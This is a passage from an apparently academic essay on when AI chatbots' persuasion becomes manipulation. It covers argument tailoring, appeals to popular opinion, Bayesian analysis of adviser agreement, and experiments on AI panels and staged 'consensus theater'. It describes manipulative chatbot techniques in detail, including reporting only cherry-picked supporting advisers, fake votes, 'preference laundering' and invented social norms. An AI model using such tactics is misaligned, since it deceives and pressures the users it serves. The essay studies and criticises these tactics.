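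Whether this tailoring is manipulative therefore depends on whether the system selects arguments for their relevance to the user's aims or only for their predicted effect. Suppose the bank refunds fund F's fee for as long as the customer holds it, so that F really is £200 cheaper than G over ten years. The customer wants to track the index cheaply, and her profile suggests she fears becoming a burden on her children. The chatbot could tell her about the £200, or say that with F her children will never have to worry about her. If it selects by predicted effect alone, it may well choose the remark about her children. But G tracks the same index and would protect them just as well, so the remark gives her no reason to prefer F.

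The two ways of selecting arguments will often produce the same reply, because relevant arguments tend to persuade better, as the meat study suggests. An auditor may therefore learn more from the system's scoring rule than from a transcript. The fees system's rule combines the two. It favours arguments that match the user's likely concerns, but it does so to raise belief in a goal chosen simply because the user disagreed with it. A good doctor, by contrast, lets the patient's aims influence the recommendation as well as the arguments for it. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* counts a turn as successful if the user's desire shifts towards the target, so its criterion measures only persuasive effect.

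ARGUS could be considered manipulative or not. Telling defenders of free speech that hate speech silences minorities gives them a reason that is relevant to their own values. But the planner also uses more appeals to emotion and credibility for audiences it expects to resist, and it chooses those appeals for their predicted effect. Since the system writes out its profile and plan before it drafts the essay, an auditor could check which considerations led to each argument.

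A rule that a chatbot's arguments must be relevant to the user's concerns also needs a rule against withholding information. Otherwise, a student who cares most about money might hear only about loan repayments and never learn something about teaching quality that would have changed her mind. Teachers also tailor their explanations, but usually to help all their pupils learn the same material. A chatbot that tailors its arguments may instead vary the information it gives people in order to lead them all to one conclusion.

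A system could also change the user's aims to make its arguments relevant. The case for personalised models includes a warning about "preference laundering", in which a system shifts what people want towards its own objectives over many conversations while appearing to serve them. A bank's chatbot might first teach a customer to care about prestige, and then recommend its most prestigious fund. Relevance should be judged by the aims she had beforehand, or would still endorse if she knew how the chatbot had influenced her. Hadoux and colleagues could reasonably assume that users' concerns stayed fixed during a short chat about fees, but this would be a poor assumption for an assistant that someone uses every day.

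How the system learns what the user cares about also matters. The meat chatbot asked users directly, so they knew what its arguments were based on. The fees system guessed from users' backgrounds and personality traits, including neuroticism, and gave them no chance to correct a wrong guess. Under Breakey's sunlight test, a chatbot could say "I'm mentioning health because you told me it matters most to you" without weakening its argument, but it would probably lose much of its influence if it had to say "I'm trying to frighten you because you seem anxious".

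## When crowd opinion is a good reason

A chatbot doesn't need a profile of the user to say that other people agree with it. The bank's chatbot might tell a customer that most investors prefer fund F, or that three other advisers, human or AI, recommend it. Walton, in *Appeal to Popular Opinion*, argues that such appeals are sometimes reasonable, although logic textbooks usually class them as fallacies because popular beliefs are often false. A visitor who asks several locals where it is safe to swim, and follows their advice, seems sensible. The task is to say when an appeal to popular opinion is reasonable.

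### Evidence, custom and pressure

An appeal to popular opinion argues that a claim is true, or a choice good, because many people accept it. In the scheme that Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno published in 2008, everybody in some group accepts a claim, and therefore the claim is true or the listener should accept it. Three critical questions go with it:

1. Does a large majority of the group accept the claim?
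2. Is there other evidence that the claim is false?
3. What reason is there to think that the majority is likely to be right?

Hahn and Hornikx (2015), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, find that these questions offer little guidance. The second applies to any claim, and the third asks for the justification that the scheme itself should supply. What counts as a justification depends on what the speaker is using popularity for.

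The popularity of a belief can be evidence that it is true. In one of Walton's examples, the people of Cedar Rapids think that a lake is a good place to swim. They have probably swum there, so their opinion is a sign that the water is safe, though it does not make the water safe.

Crowd opinion can also be information about a custom. *Common Knowledge in Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2005) discusses the philosopher David Lewis's example of Dutch drivers keeping to the right. The right-hand side is safe because other drivers keep to it too. Lewis adds that for a shared habit to be a true convention, each driver must also know that the others know about it, and so on. *Ad populum arguments in a political context* (Jansen, 2018) gives a more everyday case of someone who buys a bestseller so they can join in conversations about it.

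A majority vote can make a policy legitimate, but van Laar (2023) points out in *Arguments from Popularity* that this doesn't make the policy correct. Someone can consistently think a policy is foolish and still think the government should carry it out because most people voted for it.

Finally, speakers can appeal to popularity to put pressure on people who disagree. In a 2015 speech against admitting Syrian refugees, the Dutch politician Geert Wilders said that the whole of the Netherlands saw a catastrophe coming. Opponents pointed out that this was false, since most citizens had voted for parties with more lenient policies. The claim also implied that anyone who disagreed was not properly Dutch.

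A sentence such as "nine out of ten of our customers choose F" can be used as evidence that fund F is good or as information about a custom. The difference matters because popularity isn't evidence of quality if people are only copying each other, though it still shows what the custom is. For example, it is safe to keep right when other drivers do, even if they do so only because everyone else does. A customer comparing two funds normally needs evidence, because F's fee stays the same however many people think it is low.

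### What agreement is worth

Suppose that several advisers each say whether F or G is the better buy, and that each is right 70% of the time, whichever fund is better. They judge independently, which means that one adviser's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. With three advisers, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

- All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343.
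- Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441.

The majority of three is therefore right 78.4% of the time, and the majority of five 83.7%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result, known as the jury theorem, in 1785. If voters decide independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Dedrick uses the theorem to argue that citing popularity as evidence is not always a fallacy.

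The theorem also implies that on a subject where people do worse than chance, a majority is less likely to be right than a single person. Three advisers who are each right 40% of the time are right by majority only 35.2% of the time, and adding more advisers lowers that figure further. Jansen quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that "a wide-spread belief is more likely to be foolish than sensible", which would be true of such a subject.

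These figures apply to a majority when no one yet knows how the advisers split. A customer who hears that all three chose F knows more, and she can use Bayes' theorem to update her odds that F is better. She multiplies her earlier odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Three independent advisers all choose F with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 if F is better and 0.3³ = 0.027 if it isn't, so the ratio is 12.7. If she thought the two funds equally likely to be better, her odds on F should now be 12.7 to 1, a probability of 92.7%. If one of the three had disagreed, that adviser's choice would have cancelled out one of the others, leaving her at 70%.

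David Godden objects that the convincing examples of such appeals depend on something besides popularity. When Jansen cites the 95% of climate scientists who think the world is warming, the argument also relies on their expertise. Jansen agrees that, for claims of fact, popularity alone is not an adequate reason. That seems right, because the number of people who believe a claim is evidence for it only if there is some reason to think they do better than chance. The advisers in the example meet that condition, so their number does matter. Each is only 70% reliable, but their agreement raises the customer's confidence to 92.7%.

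### Copied opinions

If the second and third advisers just repeated the first, they would have agreed whether the first was right or wrong, so their agreement adds nothing and the customer should stay at 70%. If she thinks there is an even chance that they copied, she should go up only to about 76%. This is much closer to 70% than to 92.7% because unanimity is more common among people who copy, so it is a sign of copying.

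Even occasional copying can make a majority opinion much less reliable. Hahn and Hornikx describe a group whose members are each right 60% of the time when they judge for themselves, but have a 20% chance of adopting their leader's view instead. When the leader is right, each follower is right 68% of the time, and when the leader is wrong, 48%. The majority in a large group will therefore nearly always side with the leader, and will be right about 60% of the time, no more often than the leader alone.

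A later version of the theorem (Ladha, 1992) allows for some dependence. It guarantees that the majority is right more often than the average member as long as the chance that two members are both right stays below a threshold. For a very large group of advisers who are each right 70% of the time, that threshold is 50.7%. Two independent advisers would both be right 49% of the time, so the guarantee holds only if the dependence is slight. A group above the threshold may still do well.

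Hahn and Hornikx conclude that the scheme lacks an essential critical question about how independent the opinions are. Walton counts long discussion within a group as a further reason to trust its verdict. Hahn and Hornikx reply that discussion makes people's opinions more alike, and cite studies in which groups that talked tended to do worse than a simple combination of separate judgements. A less expert member can even improve a group by making different mistakes from the rest.

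People who cite a popular opinion have sometimes created it. In an example Jansen borrows from Jan-Werner Müller, the Turkish president Recep Tayyip Erdoğan started a debate about the death penalty, campaigned for it, and then declared that his people wanted it. A bank that advertises F as cheap and then tells customers that most people think F is cheap does the same. Independence is also doubtful when the advisers are AI systems. Three chatbots built on one language model may share its mistakes, in which case their agreement is little better evidence than the opinion of one.

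### Reporting only the supporters

A chatbot can mislead a customer even when the advisers it cites are independent. Suppose it consults ten advisers, each right 70% of the time. If at least three favour F, it truthfully tells the customer that three independent advisers recommend F, naming them but not mentioning the other seven. Otherwise, it doesn't mention advisers.

If F is the better buy, the chatbot will almost certainly find three supporters. If G is better, each adviser has a 30% chance of wrongly favouring F, and the chance that at least three of the ten will is 61.7%. The chatbot is therefore not much more likely to report three supporters when F is better than when G is. The table compares this case with the earlier ones, starting each from even odds.

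| What lies behind the report | Chance of the report if F is better | Chance if G is better | Likelihood ratio | Justified belief in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, chosen at random, favours F | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 70% |
| The only three consulted all favour F | 34.3% | 2.7% | 12.7 | 92.7% |
| One favours F and two copy | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 70% |
| Three supporters picked from ten | 99.8% | 61.7% | 1.6 | 61.8% |

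The report justifies only 61.8% confidence that F is the better buy, but a customer who thinks these three were the only advisers consulted will be 92.7% confident. She would have done better to hear from one adviser chosen at random. The three may also be a small minority. If exactly three of the ten favoured F, a customer who knew all ten opinions should give F only a 3.3% chance of being the better buy.

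The report is even weaker evidence when the chatbot consults more advisers. If it can pick its three supporters from twenty advisers, the report makes F only 50.9% likely to be better, which is hardly more than chance. Twenty human advisers would be expensive, but a program can put the same question to twenty AI advisers quickly and cheaply. A customer who knew the chatbot's policy would learn most when it didn't report three supporters, because if it couldn't find three among ten advisers, F would have only a 0.4% chance of being better.

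Asking whether the advisers judged separately doesn't expose this, because the chatbot can truthfully say yes. The customer also needs to ask how many others it consulted and what they said. The chatbot is at fault for withholding information, as it would be if it didn't mention a refund deadline. The method also fails Breakey's sunlight test, since few customers would be impressed by a chatbot that said, "I asked ten advisers, and these are three who agree with me."

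### Fallacies as weak evidence

Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford base a general account of fallacies on Bayes' theorem. They think many traditional fallacies are arguments whose evidence is usually weak, and that an argument of the same form can be strong if its content is different. For example, "ghosts exist because no one has proved that they don't" has the same form as "this drug is safe because trials have found no side effects". The drug argument is much better, because a good trial would probably have revealed any side effects, whereas nobody could easily disprove ghosts even if there were none.

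On this account, the strength of an appeal to popular opinion is a matter of degree. Agreement among three independent advisers is strong evidence, while three supporters picked from ten are weak evidence. Opinions that people would hold whether or not the claim was true have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are no evidence. The conclusion a listener should draw also depends on her prior belief. A customer who gave F only a 5% chance of being better should raise that to about 40% when three independent advisers recommend it, so she can find the argument strong and still reasonably choose G.

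Hahn and Hornikx see this as an improvement on yes-or-no critical questions. An arguer can rarely show beyond doubt that a group is reliable, and a list of questions gives no rule for combining partly satisfactory answers. With probabilities, each answer changes the result by a definite amount.

Nobody knows that an adviser is right exactly 70% of the time. Hahn and Hornikx reply that people can often judge ratios more easily than absolute probabilities, and that they can try other numbers to see how much the conclusion changes. This is a fair answer for the example of the ten advisers, because if each is right 60% of the time instead of 70%, the three supporters are even weaker evidence and the customer is still badly misled.

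Van Laar accepts the mathematics but thinks that such arguments have little weight in a discussion, because they don't show why the claim is true or address the listener's reasons for doubting it. If the customer suspects that F's refund has ended and hears that three advisers like F, she still doesn't know whether they knew about the refund. Van Laar suggests that disagreement from well-informed people may be a reason to look into the matter again before it is a reason to change one's mind. For instance, a voter who learns that respected neighbours oppose his candidate could talk to them.

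This is good advice when the reasons are available, as they are to a chatbot with the refund terms on file. It is less helpful to a customer who wouldn't understand the reasons. She has to rely on other people's judgement, and needs to know how reliable it is.

### What the calculation leaves out

A more serious objection is that a theory of evidence does not account for pressure. One chatbot might say "three independent advisers recommend F", and another might add "and I'd hate you to be the only customer who gets this wrong". The added words are not evidence about the funds, because a salesperson could say them whichever fund was better, so the likelihood ratio for the whole message is still 12.7.

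If the second customer becomes surer of F than the first, a Bayesian can say that she has given the message too much weight. But that is a criticism of her reasoning, not of the chatbot's conduct. And a Bayesian would find no error in her belief if she still thought G was better and chose F to avoid looking foolish, as people in conformity experiments sometimes go along with a group they think is wrong.

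The rules of critical discussion deal better with popularity used as intimidation. Van Laar explains that it breaks the freedom rule, because it discourages the listener from doubting, and the relevance rule, because fear of exclusion takes the place of a reason. He considers it the worst misuse of popularity, since the same fear may stop the listener from objecting to it. But the rules don't measure how strong the evidence from three advisers is, so an auditor also needs the calculation.

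### Voting on arguments

A crowd can also judge individual arguments, not just the conclusion. In *Social Abstract Argumentation* (2011), Leite and Martins extend Dung's argument graphs for debates on social networks by letting people vote on each argument. Each argument then gets a value between 0 and 1 instead of being accepted or rejected.

Eğilmez, Martins and Leite, in *Extending social abstract argumentation with votes on attacks*, set out one way to calculate it. An argument's support is its share of favourable votes, leaving aside a tiny correction that helps to prevent multiple solutions. Each attacker then reduces that support:

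value of a = support for a × (1 − value of first attacker) × (1 − value of second attacker) × …

An argument without attackers keeps its full support, and no argument can end up above its support. In the chain c → b → a from the fund example, suppose that F's refund has ended and most voters know it. The bank then uses fake accounts to cast 400 votes for c.

| Argument | Honest votes | Value | Value after 400 fake votes for c |
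|---|---|---|---|
| c: "New customers have F's fee refunded" | 10 for, 90 against | 0.10 | 410 ÷ 500 = 0.82 |
| b: "F costs more than G and tracks the same index" | 80 for, 20 against | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 0.80 × 0.18 = 0.144 |
| a: "Choose F" | 60 for, 40 against | 0.60 × 0.28 = 0.168 | 0.60 × 0.856 = 0.514 |

The fake votes triple the value of "choose F", although none is a vote for F or against its critics. Anyone who checked only the votes on a and b would notice nothing odd. The designers wanted small changes in votes to cause only small changes in the outcome, partly to make debates harder for trolls to exploit. That property protects a debate against one fake account, but not against hundreds.

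Eğilmez and colleagues address another kind of abuse by letting people vote on attacks as well as arguments. In their example, users are debating whether governments should ban smoking, and somebody posts "I like turtles" as an attack on the proposal. The remark is popular, with 19 votes for and one against, and at full strength the attack would reduce the proposal's value to 0.02. But only four of the 40 people who voted on the attack considered it a good one, so it counts for a tenth of its strength. The proposal's value is then 0.35, close to the 0.39 it would have had without the attack.

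Honest voters can use this to neutralize an irrelevant objection, but a bank could also use fake accounts to neutralize a relevant one, for example by voting that b's higher fee is no reason against choosing F. The formula turns votes into values without testing whether the votes are independent or sincere, so someone has to check this separately.

### Insincere votes

Even real people with one vote each can distort the result by voting against their own opinions. In models of judgement aggregation, each panel member accepts, rejects or is undecided about every argument, and a rule combines their positions. Rahwan and Tohmé, in *Judgement Aggregation Over Conflicting Arguments*, analyse a natural rule of voting on each argument separately and adopting the most common verdict.

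This can produce a strange result even when everyone votes honestly. Suppose a customer will buy only one of three funds, F, G and H, so the arguments for the funds all attack one another. Three advisers each accept a different fund and reject the other two. Each fund loses by two votes to one, so the panel rejects all three, although every adviser thinks the customer should buy one.

Caminada, Pigozzi and Podlaszewski, in *Manipulation in Group Argument Evaluation* (2011), study two rules that are more careful. Under the sceptical rule, the panel accepts or rejects an argument only if every member does the same. Under the credulous rule, the panel accepts an argument if at least one member accepts it and nobody rejects it, and rejects an argument if at least one member rejects it and nobody accepts it. If the panel's other verdicts don't justify a verdict, both rules then change it to "undecided".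 Accepting an argument is justified only if all its attackers are rejected, and rejecting it is justified only if at least one attacker is accepted. Caminada and colleagues assume that each member wants the panel's position to be as close as possible to their own.

An adviser can gain by lying under either rule. For the credulous rule, take a panel of two advisers considering only F and G. The first accepts G and rejects F, while the second is undecided about both. If they vote honestly, the panel accepts G and rejects F. But if the second adviser pretends to accept F and reject G, the two positions conflict and the panel is undecided about both funds. This is exactly the result the second adviser wanted, and it leaves the first worse off. The seller of an inferior fund could use the same trick to make a settled question look open.

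Caminada and colleagues prove that, under the sceptical rule, any lie that helps the liar also helps every other member. Suppose two advisers are considering all three funds. The first accepts G, the second accepts H, and both reject F. The panel is undecided about G and H because the advisers disagree about them. It must also be undecided about F, because it has accepted nothing that attacks F. The first adviser agrees with none of the panel's verdicts.

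If the first adviser pretends to prefer H, the panel accepts H and rejects the other two. The first adviser then at least gets the verdict they wanted on F, and the second gets everything they wanted. Caminada and colleagues call this a benevolent lie, but it is benevolent only towards the panel. A chatbot could truthfully report that both advisers voted for H, and a customer who took these votes for two independent opinions would be counting an opinion that the first adviser doesn't hold.

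## Experiments on crowd opinion and AI advice

Bayes' theorem shows how much agreement among advisers should count. Experiments can show how much weight people actually give it and whether they notice when it is uninformative. These experiments differ in two ways that affect what they prove. First, in some, the advisers reached their own verdicts, so their agreement carried information, while in others researchers scripted the agreement, which would have been the same whether or not the claim was true. Second, only some of the tasks had correct answers. If a task had none, the experiment can show that people came to agree more, but not that they made worse decisions.

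### Panels of AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied 348 crowdworkers in Japan who took advice from AI systems. Each participant predicted one of three things from short profiles: whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. For each of 50 profiles, the participant gave a first answer, read the advice and gave a final answer.

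In the main study, 260 people each received advice from one, three or five advisers. Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple program that classifies a case through a series of yes-or-no checks, and GPT-4o put the tree's reasons into words. Every tree classified 35 of the 50 profiles correctly (70%). The participants' first answers were correct 64% of the time.

Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one in two of the three tasks. In the income task, their final answers were right 73.7% of the time with three advisers and 70.6% with one. In the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. Panel size made no significant difference in the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly more accurate than one in any task. The trees had all been trained on the same 500 cases, so their mistakes probably overlapped, whereas five independent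 advisers should have been more useful than three.

Unanimity had a much larger effect than panel size. The table shows how people with three advisers responded when the majority contradicted their first answer.

| Task | Kept a correct answer, unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer, split panel | Corrected a wrong answer, unanimous panel | Corrected a wrong answer, split panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
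| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

In the income task, people gave up most of their correct answers when all three advisers were wrong, but kept most of them when one adviser agreed with them. They also corrected nearly all their mistakes when all three were right. The net effect on accuracy was small. When the majority contradicted a participant's first answer, the final answer was right 57% of the time with a unanimous panel and 51% with a split one.

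These averages imply that a unanimous panel that contradicted the participant was right only about half the time. This is plausible because the participant's first answer was also evidence, and a profile on which a person disagreed with all three trees was probably unusual. People who nearly always gave way therefore changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as the reverse, so conformity made some decisions worse without making decisions worse overall. Unanimous advice did not significantly improve accuracy in the income task, though it did in the other two.

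The gap between 21% and 60% may also overstate the effect of unanimity. Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomly assign which panels would agree, because agreement depended on the profile. A profile that all three trees got wrong may also have been hard for the participant, and people readily abandon an answer that was partly a guess.

With five advisers in the income task, people kept a correct answer 20% of the time against a unanimous panel, 51% when there was one dissenter and 68% when the panel split three to two. Only the difference between 20% and 68% was significant. After a three-to-two split, advice did not significantly improve accuracy in any task, which Tsuchiya and Baba attribute to confusion. Most of the opinions also cancelled each other out, so there was less to gain from the advice.

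These results suggest why a bank might want its chatbot to name only the advisers who favour F. A divided panel would then look unanimous, and a customer who had correctly preferred G might change her mind, though seeing even one dissenter would have helped her stick to her choice. The experiment didn't test this directly, because every participant saw the whole panel.

Most participants seem to have treated agreement as evidence rather than felt it as pressure. Their average ratings of the pressure they felt were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, with no significant difference between panel sizes. One participant explained a change of mind "in terms of majority voting", but another wrote, "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along". In a second study, the other 88 participants had three advisers with human names, photographs and a conversational style. These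 features did not significantly change accuracy or how often people followed the advice.

### Agreement on instruction

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people from the UK and the US discuss a factual question and a question of values in a group chat with three agents built on GPT-4o. They assigned the agents' positions in advance. For some participants, all three agents argued against their opinion throughout. Others had one opponent and two supporters. A third group also started with one opponent and two supporters, but the supporters changed sides one after the other.

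On the factual question, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest and raised people's confidence halfway through the conversation. Participants in the gradual conversion condition gained confidence later, and by the end they were more confident than those who had faced a lone opponent. Opinions on the question of values changed less, and the differences between the groups were less consistent.

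Lee and Lee conclude that agreement influences people independently of what the agents say. The design doesn't quite establish this, because three opponents also made more arguments than one did. A fairer comparison would have a single agent make all the arguments that the three made. Some participants resisted the agents' influence: they dismissed supportive agents as "yes-men", or suspected that the agents were coordinating and became surer of their original view.

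The study measured changes in opinion and confidence, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that anyone reached a worse answer. But it does make "consensus theater" a realistic concern. Lee and Lee use this term for a company or political group staging agreement among its own agents. Staging it costs almost nothing, and a user who sees three names in a chat window may assume there are three separate opinions.

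In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2025) used simulated peers to raise money. Participants said how much of their $5 fee they would give to Save the Children, talked to five agents about donating, and then decided again. When the agents resembled the participant in age, gender, ethnicity and occupation, the average donation rose from $0.23 to $1.04. When they didn't, it rose from $0.16 to $0.38, an increase that was not quite significant.

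The pilot had only 29 participants and no condition without agents, so the agents' arguments for donating may account for much of the rise. Eight of 13 people increased their donation in one group, compared with four of 16 in the other. This difference is better evidence that the peers' identities mattered, but such small groups give weak support for a general claim. The pilot also doesn't show that people were led to worse decisions, since giving more to charity is not a worse decision.

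The participants' explanations are more troubling. Four people mentioned pressure, and one said, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same." But the agents had no money to give, so no one else was donating. Agreement in the income task could at least be a sign of the right answer, whereas the custom of donating existed only in the script. A chatbot that invents a custom to make someone feel obliged relies on both conformity pressure and a falsehood, even when the cause is good.

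### The simulated fellow listener

A persuasive dialogue system can also include a companion that seems to be in the same position as the user. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, recruited 480 people in Japan to talk with a chatbot that urged them to eat regular or balanced meals. For three-quarters of them, a second chatbot called Yuu took part as a fellow listener. Yuu raised doubts in the first two of five turns, and in the third it either began to agree or kept doubting, depending on the condition.

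Some participants first had five turns of small talk with Yuu about exercise, sleep or cleaning. Among these, attitudes changed 0.625 points more on a five-point scale when Yuu gave in than when it held out. This comparison can't show whether Yuu increased the change by giving in, as the paper's title suggests, or reduced it by holding out. The table, calculated from the published differences, therefore compares each version of Yuu with the group that had no companion.

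| Companion | Attitude change compared with no companion | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Yuu gives in, after small talk | +0.267 | No |
| Yuu gives in, without small talk | −0.158 | No |
| Yuu holds out, after small talk | −0.358 | Yes |

A companion that gave in did not make persuasion significantly more effective than having no second chatbot, with or without small talk. Only the companion that held out had a significant effect, which was to make persuasion less effective. Yuu's refusal to give in therefore accounts for more than half of the 0.625-point gap.

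Sasaki and Inaba give another reason to think people were conforming. Looking back over the conversation, participants reported that their own acceptance had risen sharply at the third turn, just when Yuu gave in. But Yuu's earlier doubts had kept their acceptance below that of people without a companion, so some of the rise may have been recovery from that effect. Before the chat, participants had also practised judging whether an agent had accepted persuasion, which probably made them pay more attention to Yuu's change of mind than an ordinary user would.

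The first questionnaire asked how often people ate three meals a day or considered nutritional balance, while the second asked what they would like to do in future. Most people would like to eat better than they do, so this difference probably inflated the change in every group. The comparisons between groups are still fair, but they cover only what participants wanted to do, since nobody recorded what they later ate.

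The experiment doesn't show that people made worse decisions, because eating balanced meals is good advice. If anything, the dissenting companion made people less receptive to helpful advice. A dissenter can protect people when the panel is wrong, but one that objects regardless of the facts reduces the influence of good advice as well as bad.

The method is still a poor model for honest persuasion. Participants could see that Yuu was a dialogue agent, but its change of mind looked like a response to the arguments, even though the researchers had fixed its timing. If a bank gave its customer a companion that doubted fund F for two turns and then endorsed it, the endorsement would give her no information about F. The method would also probably fail Breakey's sunlight test, since few customers would be moved by a companion that announced in advance when it would agree.

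### AI agents in human groups

An AI agent may influence a group even when nobody has told it what to conclude. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and language-model agents described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, participants were paired at random and each wrote a description, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. Nobody learned whether a partner was human.

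The researchers measured how similar the descriptions were in the last round. Similarity was 8% higher than in an all-human group when agents made up an eighth of the group, 23% lower when they made up a third, and 15% lower when they made up half. It recovered when they made up three-quarters, but the group then settled on the agents' way of describing the shape. Groups led by humans tended to describe it as something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit, while those dominated by agents listed triangles and squares.

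When Chen and colleagues repeated the one-third condition with a smaller, weaker model, similarity rose to about the level of the most successful groups, so the drop in the middle does not hold for all mixed groups. The result for the smallest proportion is also uncertain because that group contained only three agents.

The shape has no correct description, so these results concern agreement, not the quality of decisions. Chen and colleagues argue that lists of geometric parts are harder to remember and use, but the game rewarded similarity and didn't test memory or use. The agents' descriptions were already more alike than the humans' before anyone interacted, which may be the study's most useful finding for judging AI advice. It supports the suspicion that AI advisers built on one model aren't independent, even if they never consult one another.

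### Summaries of reviews

A language model can also change what other people appear to think. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports that people were "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the original. Participants said they would buy in 84% of cases after a summary and 52% after an original, a difference of 32 percentage points and a relative increase of about 62%. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

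The design explains much of this. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, a news article about the study, the researchers recruited 70 people and chose examples in which the model had drastically changed the tone. In a reply to the paper's peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues say that every summary in the experiment had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. It is therefore unsurprising that people found these products more attractive.

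Such summaries were rare in the researchers' own data. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, reports the direction of each change for four models, all now old. Only about 4% of their summaries of Amazon reviews shifted to a positive tone. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6% to 7% of summaries by three of the models and 21% of those by the fourth. An ordinary summary by one of these models may therefore have been more likely to discourage buyers than to persuade them.

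Even the 4% is uncertain, because some apparent changes of tone may be classification errors. Another language model classified the tone of each text, and in a check on 500 reviews, its labels did not match the reviewers' own star ratings 8% of the time.

One peer reviewer objected that nobody can tell whether models distort reviews more than human summarisers do. Alessa and colleagues replied that companies use models on a scale human summarisers could never match, so what matters is whether the models' distortions are acceptable. That is a fair answer for a company deciding whether to use a model. But an accurate summary of the same review would have been a more useful comparison for understanding the effect on buyers. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of the false tone from the effect of having less to read.

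The experiment shows that a misreported opinion can change what people say they would buy. It doesn't show how many would have regretted the purchase, because a negative review may be unfair and the experiment included no independent measure of the products' quality. Each text also reported only one customer's opinion, whereas a shop's chatbot that condenses hundreds of reviews into "customers love it" could mislead people about the opinion of a whole crowd. The shop would have a financial incentive for its chatbot to do this, but nobody had asked the models in the experiment to sell anything.

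### Chatbots that cite a majority

A chatbot appeals to popular opinion most simply when it tells the user what most people do or think. Few studies seem to test this directly. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) comes closest, comparing four ways of presenting the same advice to 61 community health workers in rural India. One version was neutral, one mentioned what other health workers often do, one told first-person stories about peers, and one used the official voice of the health department.

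The workers liked the stories best, but often trusted them even when the advice was wrong. They liked the official voice least, but it prompted them to pause and check, and they became better at telling good advice from bad. Both effects were stronger when the official guidance conflicted with actual conditions.

This is evidence of worse judgement, not just more agreement, although the workers responded to scenarios rather than treating patients. It also suggests that a vivid description of one peer may be more dangerous than a statistic. A bank's chatbot might promote F more effectively by describing one delighted customer than by saying that most customers chose it, even though one satisfied customer is much weaker evidence than a well-informed majority.

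Wadhwa and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 89 randomised trials in which messages about what most people do, sent by text or printed on posters and leaflets, had largely no effect on average. When few people follow a recommendation, telling the public so can discourage others from following it. Wadhwa and colleagues think that conversation could make these messages more effective, because a chatbot seems to address the user personally. That is plausible, but the other experiments can't confirm it, because their participants watched agreement form among panels or simulated peers instead of hearing a chatbot report it.

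Comparing true and invented majorities would be even more informative. Researchers could offer people two index funds, one of which is dominated, and have a chatbot recommend the dominated one. The chatbot would mention nobody else's opinion to one group, invent a majority for a second, truthfully name three supporters picked from ten advisers to a third, and tell a fourth what all ten had said. Researchers could then measure how much harm each kind of report does by the share of each group that chose the dominated fund. They could also tell some participants how the chatbot had picked its three supporters, to test whether people discount a selected report once they know about the selection, as Bayes' theorem implies they should.

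## Experiments in which chatbots led users to worse choices

An experiment can show that a chatbot harmed people only if the experimenter knows which choices are mistakes, which is usually hard to establish. A customer who loses money in a risky fund may still have made a sensible gamble, and she may mind risk less than the researcher does. Experiments on political persuasion can't count mistakes at all when people disagree about which opinion is right. Asking participants whether they regret a choice doesn't help much, since few find out what the alternative would have given them.

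A dominated option avoids these difficulties because choosing it is a mistake whatever the market does. People buy dominated products, sometimes on advice. Greubel and colleagues cite research on Indian insurance agents who earned commission and recommended strictly dominated policies. For an experiment, though, the option must also be hard to recognise as dominated, or hardly anyone would choose it even when a chatbot recommended it.

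### Two fees on one index

Greubel and colleagues disguised the worse fund by giving each fund two fees. An investor pays the same amount, x, into a fund in each of six periods. The fund deducts a fixed commission, β, from every payment, and at the end it takes a share, α, of the accumulated value as a management fee. The investor then receives:

(x − β) × (1 − α) × growth

Both funds' growth depends only on the same index, so a boom or a crash multiplies both results by the same number and can't change which is larger.

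Suppose fund A charges a commission of 1 and a management fee of 2%, while fund B charges a commission of 2 and a management fee of 1%. The table leaves out growth, which is the same for both.

| Paid in per period | Fund A: (x − 1) × 0.98 | Fund B: (x − 2) × 0.99 | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.02 | 47.52 | A |
| 100 | 97.02 | 97.02 | Neither |
| 200 | 195.02 | 196.02 | B |

Setting the two formulas equal gives the amount at which the funds tie:

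(2 × 0.99 − 1 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01) = 100

In every possible market, fund A is better for an investor who pays in less than 100 per period, and fund B is better for one who pays in more. The choice looks like a matter of preference to an investor who compares the fees, because each fund is cheaper in one respect.

In the experiment, fund A charged a commission of 2 units and a management fee of 9%, and fund B charged 6 units and 3%, so the two cost the same for an investment of about 67 units. In each period, participants divided 100 units between the index and a savings account that paid no interest. They chose how much to invest before they saw the exact fees, so the researchers knew which fund was worse for each person, and the adviser could influence only the choice of fund.

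### Advice for and against the better fund

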